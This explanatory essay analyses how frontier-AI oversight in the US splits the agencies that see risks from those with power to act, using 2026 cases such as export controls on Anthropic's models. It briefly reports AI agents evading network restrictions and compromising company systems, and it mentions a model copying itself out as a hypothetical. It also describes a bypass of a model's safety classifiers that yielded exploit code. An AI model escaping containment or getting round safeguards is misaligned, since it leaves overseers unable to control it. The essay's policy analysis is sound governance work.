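# Gaps between visibility and authority in the oversight of frontier AI

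## What it means to see a risk without the power to act

Suppose a bank supervisor learns from the banks it oversees that a new AI model can find and exploit flaws in the software that carries payments between them. The supervisor can tell the banks to patch their systems, but it has no legal power over the company that built the model. It cannot make that company delay the release, limit access, or even answer a letter. Another agency may have that power but not know about the risk, or there may be no agency that has it.

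A visibility–authority gap exists when the body that sees a risk lacks the power to act on it, and the body with the power does not see it, does not act or does not exist. Banking, food safety, water and aviation all have long histories of this problem. Governments are now facing it again with AI, partly because they are giving parts of AI oversight to agencies set up for other purposes.

### Basic terms

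Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. In *AI Governance at the Frontier*, Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) place the frontier at or slightly past the current state of the art, so it moves as models improve. An older definition, from Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) in *Frontier AI Regulation*, covers only highly capable models that *could* pose severe risks to public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. They chose "could" because many of the precautions they proposed apply before anyone knows what a model can do. They conceded that their definition was too imprecise to put into law.

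A regulator is a public body with a legal mandate to oversee certain firms or activities. Visibility is its ability to learn of a risk through reports, inspections, testing or contact with the firms it supervises. Authority is its legal power to change what a firm does, for example by setting binding conditions, imposing fines or ordering it to stop.

The regulatory perimeter is the legal boundary around the firms and activities that a regulator may supervise. In the opening example, the banks are inside the supervisor's perimeter and the AI developer is outside it. People disagree about where to draw the perimeter for AI, since a law can apply to models, to their uses or to the companies that develop them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for covering large developers. A perimeter around uses leaves the developer outside, however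 much the regulator learns about the model from the firms that use it.

### The ladder of powers

A regulator's powers over a firm form a rough ladder.

1. *Receive voluntary information.* The firm decides what to share. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, agencies are to design a framework through which developers may give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Nothing in the order penalises a developer that declines.
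2. *Compel information.* The firm must answer. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required reports from developers, and it did so by invoking the Defense Production Act, a law about national defence supplies, as the Institute for Law & AI explains in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*.
3. *Inspect.* Officials look for themselves. Bank supervisors can read internal documents and interview employees at every level, according to Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*.
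4. *Recommend.* The regulator states what the firm ought to do, and the firm may decline. Under a comply-or-explain rule, a firm that declines must publicly give its reasons.
5. *Impose conditions.* The firm may go ahead only if it adds a safeguard, restricts access or waits.
6. *Fine.* The firm pays for breaking a rule or a condition.
7. *Stop.* The regulator halts a model's training, internal use, release or continued supply. Revoking a licence is the usual method where firms need one.

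Each power needs its own legal basis. A statute that lets an agency demand reports does not by itself let it fine a firm for what it finds in them, and an agreement to test a model before release gives no right to block the release. The 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act's authority to gather information, so an order to halt a training run would have needed another provision. The June 2026 order explicitly states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

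The first three rungs give visibility and the last three give authority. A recommendation sits awkwardly between them, because its force depends on what happens to a firm that ignores it. A bill in Congress, the American AI Security Act, would turn recommendations into something close to conditions. MeriTalk, in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) would examine the most powerful models before release, and developers would generally have to implement its recommendations before deploying them. (If the government missed its own deadline, the developer could deploy anyway.)

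The ladder is only approximate, because a regulator can have one power without having all those below it. For example, legislators can let an agency fine a company without giving it the right to enter the company's offices.

In 2023, when governments had few of these powers over AI, Anderljung and colleagues argued for starting with the weaker ones. Regulators need to understand an industry before they can choose the right targets or write rules that work, and most of what people outside the companies then knew about AI models came from nongovernmental groups. So they suggested that governments encourage safety standards and consider increasing visibility straight away, through voluntary disclosure, mandatory reporting, audits and whistleblower protection. They thought self-regulation would probably be insufficient, and they set out two stronger options: a supervisory authority that could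 fine developers or shut them out of the market, and licences. But they warned that acting too early could lock in bad rules and burden safety research. They explicitly left open which agency should hold the enforcement powers.

That order of work was sensible, but a government can take the first step and then stop. Three years later, Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, finds that researchers have developed a growing set of tools for detecting dangerous capabilities, but that much less exists to ensure a discovery leads to action.

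### Four combinations

A public body can have both visibility and authority, either one alone, or neither.

The American AI Security Act, which is still a bill, would give the NSA both visibility and authority. The agency would test a model and could, in most cases, delay its release until the developer had addressed the findings.

Visibility alone: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, examines them before release under agreements with the developers. Axios, in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), lists Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI among its partners. CAISI has no mandate to make companies report incidents and none to enforce anything, as Mehta points out. (By November 2026 it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence,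 according to the Associated Press in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.)

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, is an example of authority without visibility. It would let regulators request a developer's code, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But officials would already have to know which company to investigate, as Kwon and Casper (2026) observe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, and they would have no reason to ask about a model that never leaves the company.

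Public bodies can lack both visibility and authority. For example, a developer might put a model to work on its own research in a place whose law does not cover internal use. No public body would hear of it, and none could order a change if it did.

Having either visibility or authority is better than having neither, though probably by less than it seems. An agency with visibility alone can still warn, publish, persuade, or refer the matter to somebody with power, but it lacks leverage. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that supervisors in general need the threat of punishment to avoid becoming "well-informed spectators to a catastrophic failure". Visibility that depends on a company's goodwill is also fragile, because the company can share less next year.

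An agency with authority but no visibility, by contrast, acts late or acts on whatever the firm chose to tell it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes current oversight as mainly retrospective and dependent on the regulated firm's own analysis, with a real risk that it becomes a paper exercise. On this account, reviewers need legal power, the expertise to read the material, the practical capacity to act on it, and material complete enough for a problem to show. Kwon and Casper describe a circle that is hard to break from outside, in which oversight requires information that only oversight could compel.

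Wills proposes supervision, by which he means combining strong information-gathering powers with discretion over how to respond, starting with informal guidance and escalating to revoking a licence in extreme cases. He acknowledges drawbacks, including arbitrary decisions and supervisors who become too deferential to the industry.

### Gap, overlap and inaction

People call many failures of oversight "gaps", and it is worth being stricter, because the remedies differ.

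In an overlap, two or more agencies have authority over the same conduct. Firms may face duplicate demands and conflicting instructions, but at least one agency can act. Fragmentation, the division of one subject among several agencies, can produce both overlaps and gaps at once. An overlap can also conceal a gap if every agency assumes another is handling the problem.

*We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, cites reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, is investigating OpenAI over a loss-of-control incident. The vice chair of a White House task force has said that the government will probably use export controls against AI companies that do not cooperate. So in late 2026 at least two parts of the US government have some power over AI developers, but according to Cato it is unclear which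 agency is responsible for judging whether companies keep their safety commitments.

Inaction differs from a visibility–authority gap because one body both sees the risk and has the legal power to respond, but chooses not to. A rough test is whether, on the day the regulator learned of the risk, it could lawfully have issued an order that would have reduced it. If it could, new powers will not help, and the explanation lies in judgment, resources or politics. Inaction may be correct if the evidence is weak or the remedy would do more harm than the risk. The test is harder to apply when an agency without power passes a warning to one that has it, and the second agency does nothing. This still counts as a visibility–authority gap, since the people who understood the risk could only try to persuade others to act.

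Some gaps are deliberate. The White House ruled out mandatory preclearance in June 2026, a policy choice its supporters would defend as a necessary trade-off for fast innovation. In other cases, the government may have powers it isn't using. The administration had already imposed export controls on one leading AI company earlier in 2026, with little public justification according to Cato, so it is hard to argue that Washington has no means of stopping a developer. But it lacks a statute that sets out when officials may use such means and what reasons they must give. The same government can have too much latitude, as Cato complains, and too little authority, as most writers on frontier AI complain.

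### Why frontier AI is prone to gaps

Governments have mostly organised regulators by sector, with separate agencies for banks, medicines and aircraft. This works tolerably when a product belongs to one sector, but the same general-purpose model may draft notes in a hospital, review loans in a bank and write control software for a water utility. If it has a flaw, three regulators may each see one odd incident at one firm, and none of them has authority over the developer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* warns that a change in a shared system can affect many firms at once, and that the harm may be invisible within any single firm until it has spread through the industry. The same applies among developers. In Mehta's example, someone finds a way around the safeguards of one company's AI agent, and the method also works on similarly built agents at other companies before any company's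 own review catches it.

Defenders of sectoral regulation fairly point out that much of the necessary law already exists. A hospital, for example, must meet safety standards whether or not it uses AI. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) compares federal AI documents with expert judgments of how vulnerable each sector is. It acknowledges that existing standards may cover specific applications and save governments from building everything anew, but it also finds that the documents cover sectors unevenly. Where a document has no older framework to support it, officials may have instructions to monitor a risk but no criteria for assessing it and no means of enforcement. Risks that belong to no sector, such as those from many AI agents interacting, are poorly covered. The case for relying on existing law is therefore stronger for uses of AI than for the underlying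 model.

The same weakness appears in other countries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined which part of the AI supply chain each legal or policy provision targets. Of the provisions that give a public authority a task, only eleven target the model itself. Most target no specific part of the chain and instead set up risk registers, coordination centres and monitoring duties for future regulators. This monitoring may produce knowledge, but it gives no one power over the developer.

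A second reason is that much of the risk arises inside the developer, before any product exists for a sectoral regulator to examine. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not it ever releases the model. Kwon and Casper describe how this differs from ordinary use. Staff often work with versions that comply with any request, because the safeguards that customers get would slow research down. An internal model may also have permission to change the company's code or start training runs for other models. After a public release, regulators hear about trouble through user complaints, outside research and press coverage even when the company tells them nothing, but internal use gives them none of these sources.

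Product law makes this worse because its duties usually begin when a product reaches the market. Oversight starts earlier in other dangerous industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at power plants with live access to monitoring data, and drug companies must submit trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before they test a medicine on people. For AI, the 2025 federal bill directs evaluators to look for scheming and loss of control, which would probably appear first inside a developer, but its enforcement provisions apply only once a company releases the system. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues noted that a model could have significant effects before any broad release and suggested that licences might have to cover development as well.

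Sending reports to the agencies with the most relevant expertise can also separate visibility from authority. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what a government body needs to receive safety reports from developers: secure handling of information, technical competence, independence, and the resources and legal authority to respond. The paper describes this combination as a new "muscle" that governments will have to grow. It also suggests that different bodies might receive different reports, with cyber findings going to a cybersecurity agency and biological ones to a biosecurity agency. This makes sense for understanding the reports, but the agency that best understands a biological risk may have no power over an AI company. It must then pass the finding to an agency that does, and the warning can get lost in the handover.

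## From warning to action: where divided powers fail

A warning protects people only if several steps succeed. Someone must detect a sign of trouble, someone must interpret it as a serious risk, and the finding must reach a body with power over the firm. That body must then decide what to do, and its order must take effect before the harm occurs. A single agency that handles every step can still fail at any of them, but the same officials can notice and try again. When agencies share the steps, each boundary between them adds new ways to fail, most of which can happen without anyone behaving badly.

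Lawyers and political scientists studied these boundaries long before frontier AI. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, write that the US Congress often gives several agencies the same function, or parts of a larger one. They call the result "shared regulatory space" and see its main problem as poor coordination more than waste. Such arrangements often have no single designer. Congress adds powers piecemeal over decades, committees protect the agencies they oversee, and legislators who cannot agree on one agency may give the job to two. Because legislators vote on the parts separately, they may end up with an arrangement that nobody would choose today.

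### Detecting a risk and understanding it

Divided powers weaken detection when each agency sees only its own part of the system. When Freeman and Rossi wrote, five federal agencies regulated American finance by sector. Critics complained that the agencies duplicated work, yet let some non-bank firms escape regulation altogether. Such fragmentation makes systemic risk worse if no agency is responsible for the whole system.

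Interpreting a warning sign is a separate step from detecting it, and can be slow even within one organisation. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. That lag of about two months arose inside a company whose staff had full access. A single incident is little evidence of how long recognition usually takes, but an outside agency working from a summary would presumably have been slower.

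Other fields save time by agreeing on vocabulary beforehand. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency has standard categories for nuclear incidents, so organisations need not negotiate what a report means during a crisis. AI incidents are harder to sort. In one of Mengesha's examples, a model copies itself out of its developer's systems but then fails to improve itself, so it is unclear how dangerous the situation is. A cybersecurity agency might reasonably classify this as a data breach and a safety institute as a loss of control, and the two labels would suggest very different levels of urgency.

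### Passing the finding on

Secrecy rules are the most obvious barrier to a referral. Firms give regulators much of their information on the condition, often set by statute, that it stays confidential. An official who knows exactly which agency needs a finding may therefore break the law by sending it. Agencies can sometimes solve this in advance. In 2005 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the regulator of futures markets signed a memorandum that set out how FERC could request proprietary trading data and who it could then share the data with. But that memorandum covers a need both agencies had foreseen. Officials who come across a new kind of risk may have to negotiate before they can share anything.

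These memoranda are probably the most common coordination tool in the federal government, but Freeman and Rossi find them fragile. They look like contracts, yet courts generally cannot enforce them. There is no central database of them. Agencies sometimes negotiate one and then neglect it for years, and an agency that dislikes the terms can block the arrangement by not cooperating.

Permission to share is also different from a duty to refer. Under federal pesticide law, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "may consult" any other agency about an application, which adds little to what it could do anyway. A discretionary power leaves the choice to an official who has other work, may doubt the finding, and will get little credit if another agency acts on it. (At the egg farms behind a large American recall in 2010, one department had staff on site while another was responsible for the safety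 of the eggs.) The International Health Regulations, as Mengesha describes them, instead make escalation mandatory and set a time limit, so that governments share an early signal while they are still uncertain what it means.

### Getting a decision

A warning can arrive safely and oblige the recipient to do nothing. Congress has several ways to make an agency take another's view seriously, which Freeman and Rossi rank by how heavily they burden the agency that holds the power:

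- *Consult.* The agency must ask but may disregard the answer. In practice this can be stronger than it sounds. An agency that ignores the wildlife services' advice on an endangered species risks penalties and defeat in court.
- *Respond in public.* Before it issues pesticide rules, the EPA must seek the views of the agriculture and health secretaries. If they reply within 30 days, it must publish their comments along with its own answer.
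- *Follow by default.* FERC must adopt other agencies' recommendations on hydropower licences unless it finds that they conflict with its legal duties, and it must publish the basis for that finding.
- *Obtain consent.* The Interior Department cannot issue rules on coal-mining waste without the EPA's agreement.

In all four examples, the duty to consult applies only when the agency with authority plans to act, so it would not help a body that issues an unprompted warning. A rule in the Toxic Substances Control Act fits the problem better, because the process begins with the people who saw the risk. It sets up an interagency committee that recommends substances for the EPA to target. The EPA then has a comply-or-explain duty to either act on a recommendation or publish its reasons for not doing so.

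Disputed jurisdiction can stop a decision before anyone considers the merits. In *Designing Agencies*, Gersen (2011) separates two choices that a legislature makes when it hands out authority: whether to give it to one agency or several, and whether to cover all of a subject or only part. Gersen uses the term "underlap", the opposite of overlap, for cases where no agency receives power over a matter. In practice, statutes are often so vague that nobody can tell whether two agencies have authority, or one, or none.

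An agency that is unsure whether it has authority may deny having it. The EPA said it had no authority to regulate greenhouse gases until the Supreme Court held otherwise in 2007. The Food and Drug Administration disclaimed authority over tobacco for many years, then claimed it, and lost in the Supreme Court in 2000. Courts can also remove a potentially useful overlap in jurisdiction. A federal appeals court ruled in a 1979 case about air quality on offshore oil rigs that the EPA and the Interior Department did not share jurisdiction, because sharing would frustrate the department's authority. Much of Gersen's analysis concerns the deference that courts then gave to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. The Supreme Court abandoned that deference in 2024, so an agency unsure whether an old statute covers AI developers now has less reason to expect a court to accept its reading.

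Requiring another agency's consent can protect the public or endanger it, depending on which decision needs the consent. A power line across federal land may need approval from several agencies, any of which can block it. If an AI developer likewise needed several approvals before releasing a model, one sceptical agency could block the release. But if the model were already on sale and an order to withdraw it required a second agency's agreement, that agency could keep the model on the market by refusing.

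Agencies may also wait for each other. The legal scholar Buzbee calls this a regulatory commons, by analogy with a shared pasture that no single herder has reason to look after. When a problem is dispersed and many bodies might address it, no regulator is likely to get the blame for inaction. A regulator that acts cannot control the others, whose actions may make its rules ineffective. Each agency is therefore safer doing nothing, even if every official involved thinks that somebody should act. The legal scholar Jason Marisam, whom Freeman and Rossi cite, argues that abdication is the most common result when Congress gives two agencies the same job.

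In an opposing view, agencies compete to expand their territory. An unclear boundary could then be useful, because each agency would build up expertise in the hope of claiming the new field. Gersen takes this possibility seriously but reports only mixed evidence that agencies try to expand, and in the greenhouse gas case an agency clearly tried not to. Both accounts could be right about different problems. Agencies probably compete for work that brings visible credit and avoid work where success means nothing happens, and preventing an AI disaster is mostly the second kind.

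Uncertainty about the danger adds to the reluctance. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate policy, in which players must jointly invest enough to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. When players do not know where the threshold is or what crossing it would do, their investment collapses, even among those who want to cooperate and understand the stakes. Regulators of frontier AI are in a similar position because they disagree about how much risk is too much and cannot see what the others intend.

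### Acting before the harm

Coordination can be slow even when a legislature demands it. In 2005 Congress told the Department of Energy to coordinate federal permits for power lines. Nine agencies signed a memorandum the next year, but applicants still had to go from one agency to the next. The agencies did not agree to review applications together, with clear deadlines and a single record, until 2009. A four-year delay is tolerable for a power line but not for a bank run or contaminated water. The US savings bank Washington Mutual failed in 2008 after its regulators had disagreed about its condition. In Flint, Michigan, federal officials knew of problems with the drinking water months before they issued an emergency order.

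Regulators can save time by making some decisions in advance. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file plans for specified scenarios, setting out what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. Automatic triggers go further by requiring action once some measure crosses a threshold. Mengesha acknowledges that companies have reasons to resist, because a written trigger limits their discretion and a badly set one raises false alarms. The registry would not create any new power, but it could reveal before an emergency that every plan for some scenario relies on somebody else to issue the order.

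### An illustrative calculation

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI regulators, but they show how quickly losses accumulate along the chain.

Suppose one body has both visibility and authority. It detects a given risk with probability 0.8, and if it detects the risk, it acts with probability 0.7. The chance that it acts is

0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

Now suppose the body that detects the risk must refer it to another body, and the referral succeeds with probability 0.6. Success here means that the officials may share the finding, do share it, and persuade the recipient that the matter falls within its remit. The chance of action becomes

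0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.336, or about 0.34.

Better detection alone does not fix this. Even if the first body detected every risk, the result would be 1 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, still below 0.56. Raising the referral rate to 0.9 instead would help more, giving about 0.50. So a government that spends its whole budget on testing models might achieve more by spending some of it on the handover.

The example favours the single body by assuming that it would detect risks as well as the specialist. It might not, and expertise is one of the main reasons for dividing the work. With these numbers, the referral arrangement does better if the body with authority, working alone, would detect fewer than 48% of the risks (0.48 × 0.7 = 0.336). That seems quite possible for an obscure biological hazard.

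Time makes the comparison harsher. Say the single body needs 10 days to get from detection to an effective order, and the divided arrangement needs 30. Assume also that the harm is equally likely to strike on any day if it has not struck already, with an average wait of *m* days. The chance that an order taking *t* days comes in time is then e^(−t/m), and multiplying this by the earlier results gives the chance of action before the harm:

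| Average wait before the harm | One body, 10 days | Two bodies with a referral, 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| 30 days | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 3 days | 0.02 | below 0.001 |

For slow harms, delay hardly matters and the loss comes from the referral itself. When the harm takes about a month, a single body is more than three times as likely to act in time as separate agencies. When it takes three days, both arrangements almost always fail, so merging the agencies would achieve very little. Protection against harms that fast has to be in place before the release or the training run, because nobody will have time to order it afterwards.

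### When two regulators are better than one

So far, dividing powers has meant giving different steps to different bodies. Giving two bodies the same powers has a quite different effect. The political scientist Martin Landau defended such redundancy in 1969, when reformers tended to regard duplication as waste. He argued, much as an engineer would for a backup system, that a second agency protects the public against a random failure in the first. Freeman and Rossi imagine an offshore drilling regulator that neglects its safety standards, and a Coast Guard inspection that finds the faulty rig anyway.

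If two regulators both know of a risk and each independently acts with probability 0.7, the chance that neither acts is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the chance that at least one acts is 0.91. This is a large gain over the 0.7 chance with a single regulator, and it doesn't require either regulator to refer the risk to the other.

But regulators, unlike machine parts, know about each other and may relax as a result. If each acts with probability only 0.4, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, which is worse than having one regulator at 0.7. The break-even point is about 0.45, so both can slacken considerably before the public would be better off with one.

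Independence matters as much as effort, so a second regulator is worth more if it has its own source of information. Gersen notes that the engineering argument works best when errors are uncorrelated across agencies. Two AI regulators might both depend on one report from a developer. If that report reveals the risk with probability 0.8, the pair's chance of acting falls from 0.91 to 0.8 × 0.91, or about 0.73, and reading the report more carefully could not raise it above 0.8.

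Ting (2003) analyses the relaxation problem with a game-theoretic model in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*. A political principal, such as a legislature, chooses how many agencies should handle a task, and the agencies choose their own policies or levels of effort. Redundancy helps when the agencies want something different from the principal. It helps less if even one agency has preferences similar to the principal's, and collective action problems can then make several agencies less effective than one. Gersen explains that agencies can free-ride because the principal often sees only the joint result and cannot tell which agency did the work. The principal may not need redundancy if it can end an agency's jurisdiction.

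This suggests that a legislature should add a second AI regulator when it distrusts the first, for example because the first also promotes the industry, and should be more hesitant when it already has a willing one. Overlap can also stop firms from choosing a lenient regulator. Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, argue that after the financial crisis Congress strengthened coordination among bank regulators without considering more overlap. More overlap might have been better, because it would have prevented a bank from putting itself under the exclusive control of the weakest regulator. But any overlap can subject firms to duplicate demands.

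### What counts as control

A chain of agencies can look complete on an organisation chart even though nobody in it can stop anything. In the short version of Rosenbacke and colleagues' definition, control means that a person can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse it, and has something to lose by not doing so. Warning, auditing, publishing a report and recommending a halt do not meet this definition.

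Their fuller definition allows institutions as well as individuals to hold this capacity. Under it, control over an irreversible decision exists only if someone can prevent or constrain the action in time to change the outcome. Rosenbacke and colleagues also distinguish technical control, which is whether a system can in fact be monitored and stopped, from institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. Stopping a system requires both, since an off switch must work and someone must have the authority to use it.

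Two agencies could in principle pass this test together if referral between them were fast and reliable. Holding them accountable would be the hard part, because after a disaster the agency that saw the risk could say it passed the warning on, and the agency with authority could say the warning was unclear. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want every developer, funder, regulator and user of frontier AI to state publicly who inside an organisation can say no, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. A proper answer includes a named person, a date, a number others can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested, or an admission that there has been none.

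They also want developers to publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They concede that checking need not be quicker than building. The comparison is meant to show whether a company is starting on its next model before serious questions about the last one have been resolved.

The definition is more convincing than the remedy. Publication is the only step that Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for now, and it adds visibility without authority. They would next have developers sign contracts that give an outsider the power to stop certain actions, but they admit that a contract binds least when it matters most, since a company facing a costly stop can withdraw or move the work abroad. Lasting control would need legislation. Personal accountability has its own hazard, because officials who fear blame may choose whichever decision is easiest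 to defend. (Three of the four also work on tools for this kind of decision review, which they disclose.)

One of their smaller proposals is that a supervisor should record its decisions not to act, and that somebody should review them. This would be useful in any divided system. The record would show whether the supervisor chose not to use its power or had none.

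## Who can see and who can act in the US federal government

No statute makes any federal agency the regulator of frontier AI. Several agencies learn about models, and several have some power over the companies that build them, but they are mostly not the same agencies. This was the position in December 2026:

| Body | What it sees | Voluntary or compelled | What it can order | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
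| CAISI (Commerce Department) | Frontier models and their safeguards, often before release | Voluntary | Nothing | Agreements with developers |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (Commerce Department) | Licensed exports, and whatever companies and other agencies report | Compelled for exports; no duty to submit a model for testing | Limits on foreign nationals' access to a model | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
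| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Documents and testimony from companies it investigates | Compelled | An end to unfair or deceptive practices | Federal Trade Commission Act, mainly Section 5 |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Federal civilian networks, and software flaws that companies report | Compelled from agencies, mostly voluntary from companies | Security measures at civilian federal agencies | Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 |
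| National Security Agency (NSA) and other intelligence agencies | Foreign threats, and models' cyber capabilities through classified tests | Voluntary for developers | Nothing that binds a developer; the NSA decides which models count as "covered" | Executive Order 14409 for the model tests |
| White House | What agencies and companies tell it | Voluntary for companies | Action by federal agencies, within their existing powers | The Constitution, and statutes that delegate powers to the president |

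A president can tell agencies how to use the powers they have, but only a statute can give them a new power over a private company. An executive order can therefore change a lot in the second column of the table but very little in the fourth. For example, the White House order of 2 June 2026 required CISA to issue binding directives within 30 days, but these apply to civilian federal agencies. CISA can make an agency patch software that an AI model has shown to be vulnerable, but it cannot make the developer hold back the model.

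The Commerce Department contains both CAISI, which tests models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which can restrict them. The June order does not connect the two. The bureau can act without a CAISI result and does not have to respond to a worrying one.

### The June 2026 order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It gave the model only to selected companies that run critical infrastructure. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argued soon afterwards that this restraint was entirely Anthropic's choice, because no regulator could have required it and no government could have stopped a wide release.

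Administration officials then disagreed for weeks about how to respond. A draft order in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before other trusted partners got it, and some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). President Trump signed a version with 30 days and added the Secretary of Commerce to the list of officials to consult.

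The signed order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Commerce has only a consulting role, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the order does not name CAISI, which is part of NIST. A separate provision told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. Joining is voluntary, and so is giving the government early access to a model. The order shifted visibility towards the security agencies but gave nobody the authority to block a release.

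The 60 days ran until 1 August. The government restricted two models before then.

### Export controls on Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It gave Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive security work and released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking).

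Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Export law can apply to people inside the country because it treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, known as a deemed export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the directive as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

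The directive did not require Anthropic to withdraw the models from Americans, but the company disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

The government had acted on a report from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If those results are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but the claim is specific enough for others to check.

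The two sides negotiated for a little over two weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day. Although no statute required it, Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for testing.

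*The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* was therefore wrong that no government could stop a company from supplying such a model. But the power that Commerce found cut off all users only because Anthropic could not tell its American users from the rest. A developer with good identity checks could have kept serving Americans, including any American criminals who knew the bypass. Export controls also do little about risks inside a company. The directive locked out Anthropic's foreign staff, but US citizens could have continued to use the model internally or to train its successor. Export controls are thus a strong way to stop a product with customers around the world, but a weak way to stop a dangerous system that only Americans can access.

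### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had been showing its next model, GPT-5.6, to the government for about a month. In late June, the National Cyber Director's office and the White House's science policy office asked the company to limit the launch to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it.

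OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies on 26 June. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI submitted names and the government gave feedback. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer. The company called its cooperation voluntary and said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". It is hard to judge how voluntary the cooperation was, because Commerce had shut down a competitor's models two weeks earlier.

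CAISI did further testing, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told reporters that the company had a green light, and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official disputed the phrase: "No such permission is required or granted." The official pointed to the June order's provision against mandatory licensing and said all the testing and meetings had been voluntary.

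The official seems to be legally right. No statute backed the request to OpenAI, and the company could have refused it. But a company that knows what happened to Anthropic would not treat such a request as optional, and this gave the White House considerable practical authority that the table doesn't show.

### What happened to the testing body

CAISI's voluntary testing agreements, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces to the Biden administration, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks. Its legal position is weak even for a small agency. It has no statute of its own, so the administration can rename, redirect or silence it without asking Congress. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte has called for a law making it a permanent unit of NIST.

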